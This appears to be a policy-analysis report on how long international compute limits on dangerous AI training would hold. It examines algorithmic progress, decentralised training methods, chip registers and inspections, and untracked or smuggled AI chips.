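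Cheaper chips matter most when algorithmic progress is slow. With chips improving at this pace and r = 3, the cost of a dangerous system would fall about 4.2-fold a year, and a hundredfold cost margin would last 3.2 years instead of 4.2. At r = 60, cheaper chips shorten the time it lasts by only about a month. If a government stopped algorithmic progress completely but let chips keep improving at the same pace, it would still lose a hundredfold margin in about thirteen years.

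Cheaper chips don't loosen a limit set in FLOP or H100-equivalents, because it counts computation, but they weaken enforcement that depends on the price of a cluster and searches for large buildings.

Actual training costs have fallen about as fast as the lower estimates imply. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, cost at least $4.6 million to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Adjusted for cheaper chips, both cases suggest an r between 2 and 3. But they predate the models in Scher's data, so they don't rule out the higher rates.

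### More actors and stronger leaders

Cheaper training lets more people build a given system, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets everyone build a better system for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a "Capability X" that requires a certain level of performance and that the largest developers reach first. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies reach it too, and eventually research groups and individuals do. By then the largest developers have moved on to something more capable.

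The lifetime formula also gives the delay. An actor who can afford a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches Capability X 4.2 years after the leader at r = 3, and 2 years after at r = 10. The delay is shorter if the actor's budget grows in the meantime.

Because of the access effect, a regime has to cover more actors every year. It can begin by licensing a few companies, but later it must cover people who never had to apply for a licence. The performance effect is a problem within the licensing system, because a company that obeys a fixed limit can still train a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that by the time governments adopted their treaty, a model trained at the limit would be more capable than models of that size are today, perhaps much more.

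The performance effect has one advantage for a regime. If the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, officials can concentrate testing on a few companies and get some warning, and the leaders may be able to use the time before others catch up to build defenses. This works only if developers look for dangerous abilities, and Pilz and colleagues point out that some may be discovered only after the public, including malicious users, has had access to the model.

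The model also rests on the simplifying assumptions that everyone's budget stays constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and everyone uses only models they trained themselves. Smaller actors take longer to catch up if the leading companies keep their methods secret, and they catch up at once if a leader publishes its weights.

Leading AI developers do not always keep their advantage. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, and larger budgets improved accuracy almost not at all after that. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Some harmful tasks may have one too. An attacker does not need to match the best model in the world if a weaker one can complete the attack.

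### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes a smooth decline, but improvements often come in steps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the transformer, the standard example, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at the time. If another such step arrived just after a regime began, on top of the usual trend, a regime with a hundredfold margin at r = 3 would last 2.4 years instead of 4.2.

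The transformer may have been a much bigger step than that. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute requirement about 77-fold at the training scale common in 2017. Another jump of that size would use up almost the whole margin and leave the regime about three months.

Subtracting every possible jump from the table would count some progress twice, because the average rates already include past jumps. The danger is a jump that is unusually large or comes early. Governments can leave a margin for one by enforcing a lower compute limit than current methods seem to require, though this would ban more harmless runs.

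They could also watch for changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale of ability could detect a sudden acceleration, and in simulations it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. The method needs a steady supply of new models with public test scores. A strict regime would cut off most of that supply, and a developer working in secret would not publish scores.

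### Whether a regime must also restrict research

Governments can make a regime last longer by catching smaller runs or by slowing the research that makes small runs dangerous. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to do both. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² after 4.2 years at r = 3, or after two years at r = 10. Partly to delay that, the draft also restricts research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

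The claim that compute limits fail without restrictions on research is true of a long halt but may be false of a short one. Any fixed limit eventually fails if r, the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the compute requirement each year, stays above 1. The claim's proponents think a halt might have to last for decades, and a hundredfold margin lasts twenty years only if r is no higher than about 1.26. If the regime must last only three years, the same margin is enough at r = 3 with no restrictions on research.

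Slowing research can also greatly reduce the surveillance needed. If governments halved the pace of progress, so that the requirement fell threefold every two years instead of every year, a hundredfold margin would last 8.4 years instead of 4.2. Officials relying on enforcement alone would have to catch runs a hundred times smaller to gain the same amount of time.

People who favour a long halt disagree about how invasive restrictions would need to be. In 2026 some of them debated this online, starting from the claim that someone could probably, in principle, train a superintelligence on a laptop. If so, a ban on data centers would delay it by years or decades, but lasting prevention would eventually require controls far more intrusive than nuclear inspections.

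One side answered that governments could keep the technology from getting that far, because progress depends on industrial investment and independent researchers would not get there any time soon without it. Police would leave ordinary computer science alone and step in only when, say, someone tried to publish a way to double training efficiency. Powerful chips would run only software that an authority had approved, much as iPhones and game consoles do. Strong public disapproval would keep money and talent away from the field, and nobody would need to watch what people do at home.

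Their opponents replied that theory and small experiments would continue and might turn up a far more efficient way to build AI. Many more people would want to do AI research on their own than have ever wanted to design bombs, so stopping them would take more policing. One opponent gave the example of using lasers to enrich uranium. The authorities would certainly visit someone who was building a laser enrichment device, but as far as that opponent knew, scientists may freely invent the new lasers it would need and publish their designs.

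The example of laser enrichment supports both sides to some extent. Physicists have studied it since the 1970s without finding a cheap method that anyone could use in a basement, so decades of open basic research need not end in disaster. But if someone did find one, governments could still guard the uranium. With AI, the only scarce input left to guard would be the chips, and an efficient enough method might need only a few ordinary ones.

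The dispute depends largely on whether important advances require large experiments. Some evidence suggests they do. According to Epoch AI, a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Reasoning training, one of the biggest recent advances, would probably have been useless on the small models of 2019. If most ideas fail when developers scale them up, people without large clusters cannot tell which ones are worth pursuing.

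The transformer's advantage shows up in tiny experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a minute. The 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could run thousands of much larger experiments. The experimenters knew in advance which design had won, so discovering the transformer was harder than their results make it look. Even so, a ban on industrial research would not reliably prevent another discovery of that kind.

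One of the builders of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, used it to estimate roughly how much a hardware freeze alone would slow research. In this forecast, if the world's AI compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, fully automated programming would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030, and methods would improve at about half their normal speed on average. At half speed, a hundredfold margin would last 8.4 years if r would otherwise be 3, and four years if it would be 10. Both are shorter than "decades", although an outright ban on large-scale research would presumably slow progress further. The delay also depends heavily on when the freeze starts, since a freeze in 2029 delayed automated programming by only about a year.

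A research ban would also have to define its target. If most of the recent gains came from better data, as Epoch AI suspects, a rule against publishing new algorithms would miss the main source of progress. The ban would then have to cover companies that prepare training data, at least one of which already had annual revenue above $1 billion. Companies of that size are easy to find and regulate, which supports targeting industry first. A mathematician with a new idea is much harder to find, and stopping one would require a government to restrict what people write and discuss.

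The proposal to allow only approved software has a similar problem of definition. Phone owners accept such limits partly because no law imposes them and because they can buy an unrestricted computer instead. If the rule covered only expensive AI chips, most people would never notice it. But the arithmetic used to train AI has many other uses, so officials would have to decide which programs on those chips were training runs. As the compute requirement fell, they would have to extend the rule to cheaper chips, and so to more people.

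## Whether training can be spread over many small sites

The estimates of what satellites and inspectors can find are for training runs with all their chips in one building. If a developer can divide the chips among many small sites, each site may be too small to notice even when the run is far above a legal limit. Slow connections between sites used to prevent this. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, with some loss of efficiency, so the designers of a regime can no longer assume that a large run needs a large data center.

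### Why training normally needs fast links

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of text, and computes a gradient, a list of how much to adjust each weight. The sites average their gradients, apply the same adjustment, and start on the next batch. A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model, and the sites have to exchange gradients at every step.

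Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers sites connected at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, sending one gradient and receiving the average would take about 8 days. Training took roughly 235,000 updates, so the sites would spend about 5,000 years communicating.

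Data centers use special cabling to avoid slow connections between chips. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second, which is still thousands of times faster than a home connection.

Ordinary training also requires all the chips to finish each step together, so one broken chip stops the rest. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A data center operator can replace the broken part and restart from a saved copy. Restarting doesn't work if the computers belong to hundreds of people and one computer disconnects every few minutes.

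### How low-communication training works

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. The sites train separately for many steps and only then compare results. All M sites start from the same weights θ. After H steps on its own data, site m has slightly different weights θₘ. The sites then average their changes:

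Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

In the simplest version, the new shared model is θ − Δ, the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds, which improves the model considerably. In the original experiments, sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cut traffic 500-fold.

Later versions also shrink each message. A site sends only its largest changes, rounds them to a few bits, and saves the remainder to add to a later message. It can also send the model in pieces while training continues, so its chips are idle less. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed their messages 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps, which together reduce traffic more than 4,000-fold. A reduction of that size would shorten the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to a little over one year.

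Spreading training over many sites wastes computation, because the copies of the model at different sites drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them gives a worse model than keeping them synchronized throughout. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a centralized one. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 sites, so this figure is only a guide.

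Another method divides the model instead of the data. Each participant holds a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next, so a computer can take part even if the whole model would not fit in its memory. These results are also bulky, but Avraham and colleagues compressed them about a hundredfold.

Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards good answers, is easier to spread over many sites than pre-training. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which a distant computer can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it was trained from, though spreading out the training may not have been the cause.

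### One owner or many contributors

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two practices that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centers. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own hardware and no central body is in charge. The two practices use largely the same methods but create different problems for a regime.

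Large companies already use distributed training, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run and suit any training method.

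Such a project would not escape detection. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, about 30 times the size at which satellite searches become reliable.

Google's recent work shows that a model can be trained across distant sites without special fibre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centers can supply. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. In separate experiments, real models trained with the method had an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for ordinary training.

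*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains how the method also removes the lockstep. Each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a coordinating program merges the results once a minimum number of groups have reported. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data and leaves out any that are late. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, the chips did useful work 86 per cent of the time when split into 16 groups, compared with 40 per cent as a single group.

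Google wants this resilience for commercial reasons, but it makes enforcement harder because a training run can continue after inspectors close one of its sites. The method also lets a developer combine old and new chips in one run, so older chips stay useful longer.

### The decentralised record

Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, is the clearest demonstration of decentralised training so far. At least 70 participants helped train the 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections, with about 17 contributing at any one time. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some tests of common sense. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice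 as much text, but the newer project could draw on three more years of research on training data. The comparison therefore shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but not exactly how much it reduces quality.

Over 40 days in 2026, Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on machines from 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics cards. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a centralized run on H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping it. Based on the model's size and the amount of training text, the run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a fortieth of the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

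The size record is disputed. 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, and announced that it would train the model again in public. The number of weights does not show how much computation went into a run.

Decentralised projects use far less compute than leading AI developers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training Covenant-72B, a decentralised model, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much, and GPT-6 Astra used 1,400 to 3,500 times as much, by the rough estimate given earlier. Epoch AI had already found a thousandfold gap in December 2025.

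Epoch AI also calculated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth may have slowed since. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, a decentralised model from late 2024, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. Two runs cannot establish a trend, but at that pace the gap would not close.

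Epoch AI judged how large these networks might become by looking at two earlier projects that pooled computers. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A training network that fast could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy a gigawatt data center capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Kryś and colleagues warn that the Folding@home figure indicates only a rough scale, because protein simulation is so different from AI training. Bitcoin miners earn money, so a training network would probably have to pay its contributors to grow as large as Bitcoin's. Covenant-72B already rewarded its participants through a blockchain.

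Epoch AI concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough compute to reach the frontier this decade.

A regime has to stop dangerous systems, however, and these may need much less compute than the frontier uses. Suppose a dangerous system needs C FLOP today and the largest decentralised run uses D. If decentralised runs grow by a factor g each year while algorithmic progress lowers the requirement by a factor r, the two meet after

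years = ln(C/D) ÷ ln(g × r)

Starting from Covenant-72B, decentralised training would reach a danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2.8 years at g = 5 and r = 3, and in 1.4 years at g = 20 and r = 10. For a danger level of 10²⁵ FLOP, the times are 1.1 years and about seven months. These estimates assume that nobody interferes. Decentralised projects currently recruit in public, publish their code and show their progress on websites, all of which a government could forbid.

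A government that wanted to stop such a project could also approach the people and companies it depends on. Covenant-72B exchanged its updates through a commercial storage service, and in Pluralis-8B a single program decided which computers could join. Writing in 2025, Kryś and colleagues worried about a future network without a center, which could reorganise itself whenever a machine disappeared and would have no off switch. Several start-ups are trying to build one, but no training network was fully decentralised at that time.

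### Secret runs by one owner

Open projects are easy to find but may become hard to stop, whereas a single organisation that hides its training across many small sites is hard to find. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, modelled this second case and found that training runs above proposed legal thresholds look feasible on clusters too small to require registration, although costs rise steeply and much of the model's quality is lost.

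The result depends on a long extrapolation, because the efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and the simulated runs use up to 250 times as many. Rahman also assumes that the developer has unlimited good training text, which is generous at the largest scales. The estimates are more reliable near the lower thresholds than above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz took a calmer view in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, however many sites they use, and that a government can track what those companies buy. Cloud companies can share information about large customers, so that nobody escapes notice by renting a little from each. The article also argued that connecting small hidden sites would require large, visible fibre projects,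 though Google's four-region run and Covenant-72B have since weakened that argument. The ownership argument still holds for frontier-sized runs, but it is less reassuring if a dangerous system needs only 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, because many more organisations can afford that.

### Remedies

Rahman rated six countermeasures by judgment.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
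|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects the two that target the internet. Speed caps would have to slow everyone's connection. Most traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider can see how much data moves and where it goes, but not what it contains. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, includes traffic monitoring among the possible responses but concedes that a competent adversary might defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites similar doubts about restrictions on networking equipment, because large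 training runs now need much less bandwidth.

The memory limit would close a gap in the draft treaty, which defines a reportable cluster only by its computing speed. During training, a site's chips must hold the model, or their share of it, in fast memory, and some chips have much more memory for their speed than others. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A developer who stayed below both limits would have to train a smaller model or split it between sites, and either choice wastes computation. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary research workstations and most rendering farms would stay below the limit.

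That alone is a modest obstacle, but more sites mean more purchases, more staff and more chances of discovery. The main alternative is to lower the size limit for all unregistered clusters, which Barnett notes would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive.

A chip register would be more useful against scattered runs if future chips allowed officials to check roughly where they are. In one proposed design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Officials could then see whether chips bought for one site had moved to many others. If a large group of chips stopped responding, that would also be a warning. Another proposal would make chips stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed their licences.

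Today's chips don't have these functions, and manufacturers cannot add them later to chips that lack the right built-in software. For years, the register would therefore depend on paperwork and inspections for older chips.

Whistleblowers become more useful as an operation spreads out, since people have to buy, install and repair equipment at every site. If, for example, each employee independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, a facility with 20 staff would have an 82 per cent chance of staying secret, while an operation with 500 staff would have less than a 1 per cent chance. States can vet and threaten their employees, which makes reports much rarer and explains why Rahman gives whistleblowers a low rating against states.

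The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests extending these rewards to reports of unauthorised training runs.

Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and auditors could look for the same pattern in purchases of AI hardware. A large scattered run requires equipment worth at least many millions of dollars, which would be hard for a private company in a market economy to hide. A government can buy through its own agencies, so its purchases are much harder for outsiders to trace.

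Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia allowed each other 18 a year. Evidence from one hidden site may lead inspectors to the others. Because training with newer methods can continue after a site is lost, Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

A regime could also restrict research on low-communication training, as the draft treaty does. This would slow further improvement, but the basic methods are already public, and Avraham and colleagues have released their code. Large companies have good reasons to keep developing these methods, such as scarce electricity and frequent hardware failures. Barnett classifies the spread of distributed training as difficult to reverse. A rule made now could mainly affect how much efficiency scattered runs lose in future.

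### Which regimes survive

Licensing large companies still works for those that obey the law, because their data centers remain enormous even when they split a run among several. Scattered training weakens satellite searches and power records the most, since these can still find large sites but can no longer rule out a large run. A regime that relied on them alone would be adequate only if scattered training stayed too inefficient to reach the danger level.

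Scattering a training run weakens controls on chip supply much less. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because low-communication training changes how developers can arrange their compute but does not reduce the amount they need. Scattering actually increases the number of chips required, because the copies of the model drift apart. If a run on many sites wastes five-sixths of its computation, its owner has to obtain six times as many chips or train six times as long. A register that covers nearly every AI chip would therefore constrain a scattered run more than a centralized one of the same quality.

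*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the view of Mueller, the strongest sceptic of compute controls, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. He would be right if any computer could be used for any training run, but the largest runs currently need specialised AI chips, which officials can track. Runs as small as Pluralis-8B can be done on gaming computers, which a register of AI chips would not cover.

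For larger runs, the main weakness of a register is the chips that manufacturers sold before it began. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already in circulation. Low-communication training makes those older chips more dangerous, because their owners no longer have to gather them in one place.

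## AI chips already in the world and outside control

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. The installed base is every working AI chip already made, whoever holds it. Any part of it that stays outside the regime leaves a risk that officials can't remove by tracking every new chip, because a violator can train on old ones.

### Why the absolute number matters

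At 40 per cent utilization, 100,000 untracked H100-equivalents could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, which is close to the rough estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. A million could perform ten times as much, if someone could pool them. A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 80 H100s for a year.

Eighty hidden chips can do the same training whether the world has one million other chips or a hundred million. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore sets its limit on unmonitored hardware at a fixed number, 16 H100-equivalents, rather than a share of the world's total.

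One reply is that new production will soon far exceed the number of missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If the total stock grows as fast as sales, a million missing H100-equivalents would fall from 5 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 to 0.8 per cent two years later.

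The reply is right when the danger comes from one actor being ahead of others. A government that fears a rival's military AI mainly cares how much compute the rival has relative to its own, so it has less to fear as the rival's share shrinks. The share also matters if defenders can use their larger supply of compute to counter an attack.

The absolute number of missing chips matters if a fixed amount of compute is enough to cause a catastrophe. The draft treaty assumes this about superintelligence, and it would also forbid the owners of monitored chips to respond with larger training runs of their own. Under those conditions, the missing chips are as dangerous at 0.8 per cent of the stock as at 5 per cent. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁹ FLOP, a million H100-equivalents would take about eight years to train it, so they would be harmless for a while. But if the requirement falls by two-thirds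 each year, the same chips could train such a system in one year, starting about two years from now.

### How many chips there are and who owns them

Koopmanschap and Barten take their inventory from Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies and attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

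Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a lower total for the whole stock, more than 15 million chips, probably because it is earlier. Sales were growing so fast that Epoch AI estimates 20 million chips had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming chips take one quarter to install. The 15 million total is close to the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced, but the two figures measure different things.

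Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google alone held about a quarter. The other owners are also mostly ordinary organisations. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own hardware, national laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Most of these would probably comply with a law requiring them to declare their chips.

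It is easier to identify who owns AI chips than which data centers house them. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of the stock to specific data centers, though it looked only for large ones. It infers ownership from sales figures, company reports and analysts' estimates, and attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Sellers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server assembler, so their accounts may not show where the chips went next.

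The figure of a million unaccounted for is therefore very rough. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error in its treatment of Oracle's chips that had inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole estimate of missing chips. A chip with no known owner in a public database may also still be known to the government of the country where it sits.

### What smuggling adds

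The best-documented uncontrolled chips are those that smugglers took to China after the United States restricted exports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all compute in China. Most of these chips were presumably first sold legally to someone else, so they are probably already counted in the 20.2 million and may make up much of the missing million.

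The researchers reached this number by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, they added up public allegations of diverted chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold, which gave 700,000.

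The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. The researchers assumed about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Other estimates are similar, but they are less independent than they seem. The news site ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI followed the center's method to count dealers.

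Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though some of those chips may also appear in the criminal cases.

Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion:

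- **Supermicro.** US prosecutors charged several employees of this server maker with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. Epoch AI puts the shipments at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors stated explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI reads other parts of the indictment as implying at least half of the total.
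- **Megaspeed.** Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own count at its sites found the equivalent of some 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved that they went to China.

Most other cases are far smaller. One involved 1,776 H100s, and another involved 400 older A100s. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

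The US has since relaxed its export rules. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China, most of them presumably H200s, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent. Legal sales could therefore put more chips in China than smugglers have. If China joins the regime, its government can order the buyers to declare these chips; otherwise, every AI chip in the country is outside the regime's control.

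### Why pooling is the weak assumption

The figure of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a million chips assumes that one actor obtains all of them and runs them on one project for a year. Low-communication training makes the distance between chips less of an obstacle, but they still belong to many people who use them for other things. They also differ in speed and memory, and some have probably failed or not been installed.

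The Chinese grey market shows how scattered the chips can be. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors, many with dozens of chips to sell each month. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A private group that tried to buy 100,000 chips from sellers like these would need hundreds of deals, which would push up the price and give many people a chance to report the group.

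In the Supermicro case, however, a single company allegedly received more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. It passed the servers to brokers, so many different users may now have them. But a state could order such a company to keep the chips together, or requisition them from their owners later. The full million is best treated as an upper limit for a determined state, and the floor for a private group is much lower. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous, though, 80 chips are enough to complete one in a year, so a single order of 200 would be too many and it hardly matters whether owners can pool their chips.

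### Whether old chips wear out

If production outside the regime stopped, the untracked stock would slowly shrink as chips failed, though the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, because hardware generally lasts several years and the exact lifetime is disputed. It assumes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier still work.

Owners usually retire a chip when a newer one does the same work more cheaply, which can happen long before the old one breaks. Epoch AI found that a generation of Nvidia chips typically falls below half of all Nvidia computing power about four years after its launch. But that share can fall simply because newer chips are added, even if the old ones keep running. The old chips can still train a model, and someone who cannot buy new ones has a good reason to keep using them.

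Better training methods also make each surviving chip more useful. If a fraction s of the untracked chips survives each year and the compute requirement falls by a factor r, the danger from those chips changes each year by a factor of

s × r

The floor falls only if the number of working chips shrinks faster than the compute needed for a dangerous system. If that compute falls threefold each year (r = 3), more than two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year. If 10 per cent failed each year, a million chips would shrink to 590,000 in five years, while the compute needed would fall 243-fold.

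Wear matters much more if a regime also slows research. At r = 1.26, the rate at which a hundredfold margin lasts twenty years, the floor falls if just over a fifth of the chips fail each year. That failure rate might be realistic for chips whose owners cannot get spare parts or repairs from the manufacturer, but there is no good public data to test it.

### Chips the register would not cover

China makes its own AI chips, mostly through Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

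Those percentages ease the worry that China will overtake the United States, but they could still amount to many uncontrolled chips. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it gained about 30 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia supplies somewhat more than 60 per cent of the total by Epoch AI's estimate, so 4 per cent of its output would be around 700,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough upper bound, but even a quarter of it could exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year. If China were in the regime, inspectors could count the chips at the factory as they would elsewhere.

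The 20.2 million figure excludes consumer graphics cards, because Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. The omitted stock could be large. For example, ten million gaming cards, each a tenth as fast as an H100, would equal a million H100-equivalents.

The assumption that chips could be pooled is even weaker for gaming cards. They are in millions of homes, most have too little memory to hold a large model, and their owners want them for games. Even Folding@home, at its peak, had a nominal speed equal to only about 2,400 H100s, and Pluralis-8B, trained mostly on consumer cards, stayed far below the draft treaty's limit. For now, a regime aimed at runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more can probably leave gaming computers alone. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this may change, because better chips and methods will let consumer cards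 do work that now needs a data center.

### Bringing old chips under control

Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to bring most existing chips into a regime by requiring owners to declare them at the start. This requires a law, a deadline, penalties for hiding chips and a way to check the declarations. It works best on companies with a business to lose, and these companies own most of the existing chips.

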